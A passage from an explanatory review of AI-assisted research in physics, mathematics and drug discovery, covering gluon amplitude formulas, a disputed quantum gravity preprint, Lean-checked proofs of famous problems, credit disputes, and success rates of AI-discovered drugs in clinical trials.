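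The usual argument relies on counting. Each of the *n* gluons has a polarisation vector, and every term in the calculation must pair each of these vectors with another vector. With a convenient choice of reference, the polarisation vectors are all perpendicular, so pairing any two of them gives zero. A nonzero term would have to pair each of them with a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

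That choice of reference involves dividing by a quantity ⟨1*a*⟩ for each other gluon *a*. If these quantities are zero, the choice is not allowed and the argument fails. In ordinary spacetime, real gluons that meet this condition all travel in the same direction. But in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, a second set of quantities, [*ij*], can still be non-zero, and so can the amplitude.

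The assumption was not quite universal. Guevara and colleagues cite Edward Witten's earlier work on where such amplitudes could exist, and physicists already knew the three-gluon amplitude was an exception. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still gives the general argument and adds the new results as a special case.

#### What people and models did

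Guevara and colleagues derived a recursion, a rule for building each amplitude from smaller ones, and wrote out the results for up to six gluons. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the sign of [*ij*], either +1 or −1, the four-gluon result is

½(*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄).

The five-gluon formula has eight terms and the six-gluon formula has 32. The team then considered the special case in which one minus gluon decays into plus gluons. Here the four-gluon expression equals

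½(*s*₁₂ + *s*₂₃) × ½(*s*₃₄ + *s*₄₁),

and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro guessed that the same pattern continues for any number of gluons. The amplitude is then a product of *n* − 2 brackets, each of which is +1, −1 or 0. Six gluons need four brackets instead of 32 terms.

An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, which took about 12 hours according to the company's announcement. The human authors checked the solution by hand with the recursion. They also confirmed that it obeys several rules that gluon amplitudes must satisfy, including Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes what happens as one gluon's energy approaches zero. The rules are strong checks because the formula does not obviously obey any of them.

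The division of work is fairly clear. People chose the problem, noticed the loophole and did the initial calculations. The models found the pattern in those calculations and proved that it continues. Two of the five authors were affiliated with OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the models' part as important.

#### How important the formula is

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist, described the work in OpenAI's announcement as research of journal quality. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading expert on amplitudes, said there that finding simple formulas of this kind was fiddly work that he had long thought computers might automate. That seems a fair description of the machine's contribution. (The company chose which comments to publish, so critics would not have appeared.)

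No collider can measure these amplitudes directly, because they require Klein space or complex momenta. Guevara and colleagues say that the amplitudes' role in the wider theory "remains to be understood". The same team extended the result to gravity a month later in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), and another group found a version with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force-carrying particles. The formula is new, proved and useful to specialists, but it has no known consequence for an experiment.

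### Radiation from cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. If they exist, loops of them should produce gravitational waves, and predicting their strength at each frequency requires solving an integral. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, solved this integral for one family of loops with Google's Gemini Deep Think.

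The integral covers all directions *r* on a sphere and multiplies two factors of the form

*f*(*t*) = (1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(*N*π*t*)) / (1 − *t*²),

where *N* is a whole number that labels the frequency. In one factor, *t* measures how closely *r* lines up with one fixed direction, and in the other it does the same for a second fixed direction. The denominator vanishes at *t* = ±1, which makes ordinary numerical methods unstable. An earlier attempt with AI had produced only partial answers.

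The system used a score to guide its search, much as BACON did. Gemini proposed an intermediate formula along with code to evaluate it, and software compared the result with an accurate numerical value of the integral. If a formula failed, the system returned it to the model with the size of the error. The software rejected more than 80% of the roughly 600 candidates. When a method worked, the team told the model not to use it again, and so collected six different solutions.

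The best solution expresses *f* as a sum of Gegenbauer polynomials, a standard family of functions. To find each polynomial's coefficient, one multiplies *f* by 1 − *t*², which cancels the troublesome denominator. A physicist could have thought of this, and it is easy to follow once pointed out.

The abstract describes the system as "autonomously solving" the problem, but people were more involved than that suggests. After the search produced an infinite sum, a researcher gave the results to a larger version of Gemini and asked it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. That model found an error in one of the six methods and, while correcting it, worked out how to reduce the infinite sum to a finite one. Brenner and colleagues call this step a handoff between people and AI "rather than a fully autonomous pipeline".

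The formula is easy to test, since anyone can choose a frequency and an angle and evaluate the integral directly. Its physical importance depends on whether cosmic strings exist, and nobody has detected one.

### Gluons, knots and a wrong formula

*Gluons and Knots* (Guevara, 2026) gives a new formula for the gluon amplitudes that holds outside the special decay case. An automated system, Black-Box-Arena, proposed the formula's structure. Guevara reports that the system's formula was incorrect but close enough in form to repair. A search that rejects every incorrect formula would probably have missed the idea.

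The new formula starts with a polygon drawn from the gluons' momenta. In the special case where these amplitudes are non-zero, the part of each gluon's momentum that still matters is an arrow in a plane. The arrows add up to zero, so placing them end to end makes a closed polygon, which may cross itself. As the polygon changes shape, the amplitude changes only at certain moments, such as when a corner passes through an edge. Seven gluons alone can form 3,424 kinds of polygon, which makes listing the cases impractical.

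Guevara cuts the polygon at its crossings into pieces that each turn only left or only right. Choosing which strand passes over at each remaining crossing turns a piece into a knot, which mathematicians already describe with a polynomial. The formula multiplies together one coefficient from each piece's polynomial, then adds up these products, with suitable signs, over all the allowed ways of cutting.

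For a five-pointed star, the original five-gluon formula has eight terms of ¼ each, all with the same sign, which add to 2. The knot formula gives the same answer from a single knot. Stars with more points give 5, 14 and so on, up to a sign. These are the Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems. The match between two such different calculations is good evidence for the knot formula.

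The first version of the paper had no proof for one of the ways three edges can cross at a point, although computer checks for up to nine gluons found no exceptions. GPT-6 Astra later found a different proof, and a version of it now exists in Lean, a proof-checking language. The AI systems therefore contributed a formula that was wrong but had a useful structure, and later a proof. In between, Guevara corrected the formula and connected it to physics.

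### Problems from physicists' drawers

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, tried to measure how often current models fail at such calculations, which published successes do not show. He used results that physicists had found but never published. Each answered a real research problem that would take a leading expert about a day. Since the answers had never appeared online, the models were unlikely to have seen them.

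Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results in September 2026. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. The set had grown in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the second is very high for problems this difficult.

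The test is good evidence that models can now do much of the calculation in theoretical physics. People set every problem, so it did not measure whether models can choose what to calculate.

### Stephen Hsu's paper

In 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu announced a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, had come from GPT-5. The paper is about whether quantum theory can be made nonlinear without contradicting special relativity. Ordinary quantum theory is linear, which means that any combination of two possible histories of a system is also a possible history.

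Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. An argument that Nicolas Gisin published around 1990 shows the difficulty. Suppose that two laboratories share an entangled pair of particles. The first can measure its particle in a way that leaves the other as 0 or 1, with equal chances. Alternatively, it can leave the other in one of two combinations of 0 and 1, called + and −, also with equal chances. Quantum theory describes both cases by the same mixture:

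½|0⟩⟨0| + ½|1⟩⟨1| = ½|+⟩⟨+| + ½|−⟩⟨−|.

Under a linear law, the two cases stay identical, so the second laboratory cannot tell which measurement the first one made. A nonlinear law can make the cases differ, which would let the first laboratory send a signal faster than light.

Oppenheim later added a more serious objection, that the AI had also "pointed it in the wrong direction", and posted a manuscript explaining why. If he is right, the paper's central idea was invalid as well as unoriginal, and peer review missed both problems. In his post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematician Peter Woit argued that theoretical physics already had strong pressure to publish and no mechanism for filtering out bad work, so AI would only add to the large volume of it. One commenter on the post thought calling Hsu's paper nonsense was too harsh.

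### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

The most ambitious claim came a year later, on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a preprint proposing a quantum theory of gravity in empty four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists have looked for such a theory for about a century. If they treat gravity like the other forces and calculate quantum corrections, they get infinities that they can remove only by adding infinitely many new constants.

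Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, credits "detailed, back and forth collaboration with GPT-6 Astra" for several calculations and proofs. The work took many months and about 400 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The acknowledgements do not identify the proofs, so outsiders cannot judge the model's contribution as they can for Yin's spin theorem.

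Chandrasekaran lists only a Stanford position on the title page, but in the acknowledgements thanks "my OpenAI colleagues" and the company for the computing. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the paper online.

#### What the preprint claims

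Chandrasekaran considers a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that a signal can pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Light rays form its boundary. Einstein's equations include constraints, which limit the possible states of gravity at any moment. On this boundary, the constraints are simple enough to solve exactly. Chandrasekaran solves them first and then applies quantum theory to what remains.

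The preprint argues that gravity itself removes the infinities. Gravitational waves distort and focus the light rays, and this effect keeps certain quantities finite even when they include waves of arbitrarily short length. It also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. From this, Chandrasekaran obtains the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole,

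*S* = *A* / (4*G*ħ),

where *A* is the area of its surface, *G* is Newton's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the speed of light is 1. The preprint also recovers a small correction to this formula that Ashoke Sen had calculated in another way, and Einstein's equations at low energies.

Agreement with Sen is a useful but weak check. The correction depends only on how gravity behaves over long distances, which physicists already understand. Any sound theory should reproduce it, so matching it does not help physicists choose between theories.

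#### Oppenheim's objections

The day after the preprint appeared, Oppenheim (2026) wrote in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He called Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thought the classical part of the calculation looked sound, but he proposed three tests for any such theory and argued that this one fails them all.

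| Test | What Chandrasekaran offers | Oppenheim's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it give black-hole entropy by counting microscopic states? | A calculation that relies on the diamond having finitely many states | It does not count the states, and the proof that they are finite in number assumes what it should prove |
| Do its predictions stay the same in any system of coordinates? | A set of rules that includes this symmetry | Nobody has shown that the rules are consistent or that any theory satisfies them |
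| Does it become general relativity at large scales? | A derivation of Einstein's equations with the first quantum correction | The derivation relies on an energy operator that the paper never constructs |

Oppenheim also objects to solving the constraints before applying quantum theory, because the many ways of doing this will probably lead to different theories. He expects yet another result from applying quantum theory first and imposing the constraints afterwards. Chandrasekaran lists both issues as open questions and shows that the two orders agree in one simple case. He therefore partly anticipates the objection but does not answer it.

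Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this type of theory and check the preprint against each. They listed 21 and concluded that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work, so these numbers are weaker evidence than his own arguments. He also has a rival theory, in which gravity is not quantum, so he may be quicker than most to see faults in attempts to quantise it.

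Another physicist's blog post, atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), also relied on Claude to read and discuss the preprint and concluded that important issues remained. Experts need weeks to check an 83-page paper, so they understandably ask models for help, but two reviews by versions of the same model are not really independent.

#### Mogni's comment

A more detailed criticism, Mogni's *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026), followed within days. It examines the claim that a diamond has finitely many states.

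Chandrasekaran limits the size of a diamond with a "clock" that measures how far a light ray travels along the boundary before reaching the corner where the two halves meet. Gravitational waves delay the ray, and the delay depends on the square of a quantity called the shear. The theory keeps only states whose clock reading is below a chosen maximum.

The trouble comes from the uncertainty principle. Let *X* and *Y* be measurements of the shear in two overlapping patterns of width *h* along the ray. Quantum theory requires

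⟨*X*²⟩ + ⟨*Y*²⟩ ≥ |⟨*XY* − *YX*⟩|,

and in a simplified version of the theory the right-hand side grows in proportion to 1/*h*. As the patterns become narrower, the squared shear increases without limit in every possible state, and so does the clock reading. No state then remains below the maximum, and the diamond has no states at all instead of a finite number.

A common remedy is to subtract the part of the shear present even in empty space. But the result can be negative, and Chandrasekaran needs it to be positive to limit the diamond's area. Mogni shows that, under certain assumptions, the subtraction leaves infinitely many states in another simplified version.

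These results concern simplified versions of the theory, and Mogni says the full theory might behave differently, so they do not refute it. But they show that the preprint has not established a step its entropy calculation depends on. Chandrasekaran concedes a related gap in the open questions, where a fully rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done". The preprint also does not calculate how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other, which would be an obvious test of whether the theory avoids the old infinities.

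In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit considered a different preprint from about the same time to be of more interest to fundamental physics, and distinguished it from what he called the "slopocalypse". In that preprint, Craig, now on a year's visit to OpenAI, extended a mathematical result about simulating certain particles on a grid. He proposed the strategy, revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and credits the model with leading the proof. This way of working is better suited to a narrow problem with a definite end point than to a whole theory of gravity.

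### Why a correct derivation can be false about nature

Even if Chandrasekaran filled every gap, the theory might not describe the real world, because a derivation shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory that united three of the four known forces. Its mathematics was sound, and it implied that protons decay after about 10³⁰ years on average. A thousand tonnes of water contains roughly 3 × 10³² protons, so hundreds should have decayed each year. Physicists built large underground tanks of water to look for the decays and saw none. By the mid-1980s they had ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

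Quantum gravity is much harder to test. Its effects should become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the Large Hadron Collider's. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, the entropy correction that the preprint recovers would be more than 70 orders of magnitude smaller than the main term. Experiments with tiny masses may eventually show whether gravity can entangle two objects. That result would help decide between Oppenheim's theory and theories like Chandrasekaran's, but it would not show which quantum theory of gravity is right.

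Formal checking could help sooner, because some of the dispute over the preprint is purely mathematical, including whether a diamond has finitely many states. Oppenheim says that physics has nothing like Lean, which is true for testing whether a theory describes nature. But if Chandrasekaran stated the assumptions precisely enough, Lean could check whether the conclusion follows from them. Guevara did this for the knot formula, where the assumptions came from established physics. For quantum gravity, writing down a consistent set of assumptions is a large part of the unsolved problem.

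## Case reports in mathematics, where proofs can be checked

A theorem only has to follow from its assumptions, so it doesn't need the experimental tests that are so hard to carry out for theories of quantum gravity. Software can now check whether a proof is valid, even if a machine wrote it and nobody has read it. Most arguments about AI in mathematics are therefore about whether a result is new, whether it matters and who should get credit.

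### What a proof checker verifies

Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow logically from axioms, definitions or theorems that Lean has already accepted. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Authors can cite mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Translating a proof into a form that a computer can check used to be extremely slow. For the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, this took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

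People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless author might write in Lean that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would probably be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. For one AI-written proof about finite groups, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

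Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new or important, so a correct proof passes even if mathematicians have known the result since 1950.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in many papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. The problems have become a popular test for AI systems.

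That month Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were already in published papers. Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution, and Weil deleted the post. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the work more accurately, as locating published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. The search was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that someone had already solved.

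In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced its own proofs for several problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated them into Lean. The proofs were valid, but some of the results were already known. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397 had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

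The same month, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most informative count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They ran an agent on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Software discarded the weaker answers, and experts graded 200 of those that remained.

| Experts' verdict | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a misreading of the problem | 50 |
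| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

A proof checker would have caught the 137 wrong answers. It might not have caught the 50 misreadings, since each was a valid proof that answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also reports five apparently new solutions, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives four. These counts are provisional because someone may still find an earlier proof. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

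The unit-distance problem was different because many mathematicians had worked on it. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 pairs. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), OpenAI announced that its general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. People have since verified a shorter version of the argument, according to *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026).

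IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind later combined language models with Lean and solved nine more Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. Because Lean checks the proofs, experts no longer need to search them for errors. They can concentrate on the statements and the literature, where many of the earlier answers failed.

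### The Navier–Stokes equations

Results on much more famous problems followed in the autumn. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its velocity growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof settles it.

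The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the result in 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of about 13 million each. People chose the problem after trying the model on several, and the agents found the proof. OpenAI released the proof in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, and said it would not claim the prize.

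Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a stronger solution came on 20 November from Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent, called *ω*, to be 2.

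In autumn 2026, OpenAI released a two-part proof, written by its models, that it is 9/4 instead. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, sets out the two parts. On 2 October, the company published the argument that methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist, and on 24 November the argument that no method can do better. For two matrices with 10,000 rows each, the later paper's theorem implies that any method needs at least

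*n*^(9/4) / 2 = 10⁹ / 2 = 500 million

multiplications or divisions. The ordinary method uses a trillion. The new method will not speed up real computers, because the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become very large.

People and software checked different parts of the result. Rafael Pass found another proof that 9/4 is achievable, and three other mathematicians extended it to every number system that allows division. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, but not the exact minimum for each size of matrix. The formal version also leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. This matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent in infinite number systems.

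The result belongs to a large collection that OpenAI began releasing in October. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 730 manuscripts in 375 series and says that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 questions to its model. The validity of a proof, unlike the strength of a statistical result, does not depend on how many other attempts were made. But a reader who sees only the successes will overestimate how often the model succeeds.

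"Checked in Lean" also doesn't always mean that a paper's main theorem was checked. Buzzard found that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

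### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as possible. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, then for every *x* above 2,657

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / (8π),

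where the π on the right is the usual 3.14. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million, and it is actually off by 38,263.

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, on 20 November 2026, the same day as the stronger Navier–Stokes result. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This was a closer collaboration than OpenAI's 88-hour search.

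The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Maintainers of Lean and mathlib had certified it by the next day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what they checked.

| Question | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It was already in mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
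| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with mathlib's version |
| Is every step valid? | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Few long proofs, if any, have been checked more thoroughly than this one. Using several checkers matters because Lean itself can have bugs, and earlier in the year its developers dealt with one in the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

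### Who should get the credit

The Navier–Stokes announcement started a dispute that a proof checker can't settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on how fluids break down for about a year, without official backing from their employers. They used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models, and built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa's work on external forces. On 15 August they obtained a result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had a first proof in Lean a week later and were turning the machine-generated arguments into readable papers.

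OpenAI says it began its search on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and had its proof on 5 September. Buckmaster contacted the company on 3 September because he had heard that it had learned of his progress. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) reports that Buckmaster announced the Euler result and accused OpenAI of misconduct, and that OpenAI published its own result the next day.

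*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) describes one complaint that the pair's work, done partly in Codex, may have influenced OpenAI's model without credit. Buckmaster also alleges that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice suggested leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he works at Anthropic. The two sides give different accounts of these conversations.

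If OpenAI's dates are right, its agents started before Buckmaster got in touch, so he cannot have prompted the search himself, but the dates do not rule out influence from the earlier Codex sessions. Both results involve an external force, which is weak evidence of copying because the official problem allows one and Córdoba and Martínez Zoroa had already studied the approach. As in the dispute over Mestre's notes on the ART enzymes, outsiders would need the company's training data and logs to settle the question. Even without copying, the rumours helped OpenAI, because a company is more willing to use 130 billion tokens on a problem if it believes someone has just solved it.

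The quarrel reached a wider public in October, when Ghosh (2026) covered it for the BBC in *The maths bust-up fuelling fears that AI is undermining science*. The article's introduction says that people are questioning the accuracy of AI discoveries. That concern is fair for proofs nobody has formalised, including the three that OpenAI withdrew, but accuracy is a much smaller issue for the famous results, which come with Lean proofs.

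### Proofs that people do not understand

The more lasting complaint has been about explanation. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) introduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a means to understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which others then simplified and taught. The signatories fear that rushed announcements leave out this work and proper citations.

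Terence Tao, one of the signatories, said more bluntly on a podcast in November that AI companies were "sitting on this pile of toxic waste" and did only minimal cleaning up (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). He still calls AI a wonderful tool, and in June *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) described his enthusiasm for dividing problems into small pieces that software can check.

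Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it do not know what to ask next. In the matrix paper, for example, the model proved on the way to its main theorem that a certain kind of circuit needs more than a fixed number of components per item to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had wanted a result of this kind since the 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI noticed the result, and that two outside mathematicians found it by reading the proof.

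András Juhász of Oxford replies to the critics in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He argues that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people or machines. Buzzard and six other Lean experts take a middle position in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They support large-scale formalisation but warn that haste could cause lasting damage.

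People seem to learn more from some machine proofs than from others. The October matrix result led to new human proofs within weeks. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, rewrote the argument for other researchers and added an explicit algorithm. The Riemann proof has no readable version yet. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

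## Counts across many projects

Most case reports cover projects that succeeded or failed conspicuously, so even a long list of reports cannot show how the average project turns out. Finding that out requires counting every project, including the ones nobody announced. Such counts exist for drugs in clinical trials and for published papers, but are scarce for earlier stages of research.

### The missing denominator

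Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, which often only the developers know. Google DeepMind's team published that number for the Erdős problems, and five apparently new answers look much less impressive beside 700 attempts.

Selective reporting can distort a success rate a great deal even if every announcement is true. If a method succeeds in a share *s* of projects, and developers announce a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, then the share of announced projects that are successes is

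*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

Suppose the method works 10% of the time, and developers announce 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Half of the announced projects will then be successes, and the method will look five times better than it is. (The numbers are invented.)

Drug companies can drop a molecule before human trials without telling anyone. BCG's *AI Drug Discovery*, a study of 24 companies founded around AI, estimated that their combined early pipeline was half the size of the big drug companies' in-house pipeline. It warned that the AI companies may have over-reported their programmes and the big companies may have under-reported theirs. It found detailed information on targets for only about a quarter of the AI programmes. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* lists the lack of data on failed experiments as one reason AI-designed drugs fail later.

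### Success rates in clinical trials

Failures are harder to hide once a drug is in human trials, because companies must register most of the larger trials and investors follow the results. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues, led by consultants at BCG, published the first careful count. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reviews the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and identifies 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. The count included new molecules, vaccines, old drugs with new uses, and drugs for targets that AI had found. About half of the studies were in cancer.

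Few of the 75 had results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 67 were still in trials in 2023 and gives historical success rates for comparison. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes a second set of rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| | Phase I | Phase II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
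| 95% confidence interval | 68% to 97% | 12% to 74% |
| Historical average in the cancer review | 40% to 65% | About 40% |
| Share of all drugs that move on, according to the FDA | About 70% | About 33% |

The intervals come from an exact calculation. The phase II result is compatible with success rates from very low to very high. If ten ordinary drugs each had a 33% chance of success, four or more would succeed 43% of the time.

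The phase I result is stronger, but its strength depends on the baseline. If the true success rate were 50%, a group of 24 drugs would have 21 or more successes about once in 7,000 tries. At 65% this would happen 1.3% of the time, and at the FDA's 70% about 4% of the time. AI-discovered drugs probably did do better than average in phase I, though perhaps by less than the 20 to 50 percentage points suggested by a comparison with the older averages.

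The count has other weaknesses. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many of the outcomes come from the companies' own statements. Companies also decide for themselves whether a drug moves to the next phase, and a company whose share price depends on its AI platform may continue with a drug that a larger company would drop.

#### Three explanations for the phase I result

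One explanation is that AI designs better molecules. Phase I success depends heavily on the molecule, while phase II success also depends on the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues on these grounds that AI has become good at making well-behaved molecules but has not made it easier to tell which targets matter.

The investment data company PitchBook suggested instead that the companies had chosen better targets, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If so, the benefit should be clearest in phase II, but there is no good sign of it there yet.

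The third explanation is that the companies chose safer targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology with familiar chemistry, where unpleasant surprises in phase I are less likely. Suppose that 80% of drugs for well-known targets pass phase I and 50% of drugs for new targets do, no matter who designs them. If AI companies choose well-known targets for 90% of their projects and other companies for 40%, their success rates will be 77% and 62%. The AI companies would be 15 points ahead even if their software contributed nothing. (These numbers are also invented.)

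A similar effect probably explains part of the result. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes the large number of cancer programmes to the data available on kinases and warns against treating the pipeline as evidence that AI improves success rates. A fair test would compare AI-designed drugs with others that act on the same targets, but 24 drugs are too few to divide this way.

#### Newer counts

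The most useful update comes from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that sells data and trial services to the drug industry. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years for AI-enabled drugs at small companies. Roland calls this a substantial advantage over other drugs at companies of the same type and size. That comparison is fairer than one with a historical average for the whole industry. In phase II the AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others, and too few had finished phase III to analyse.

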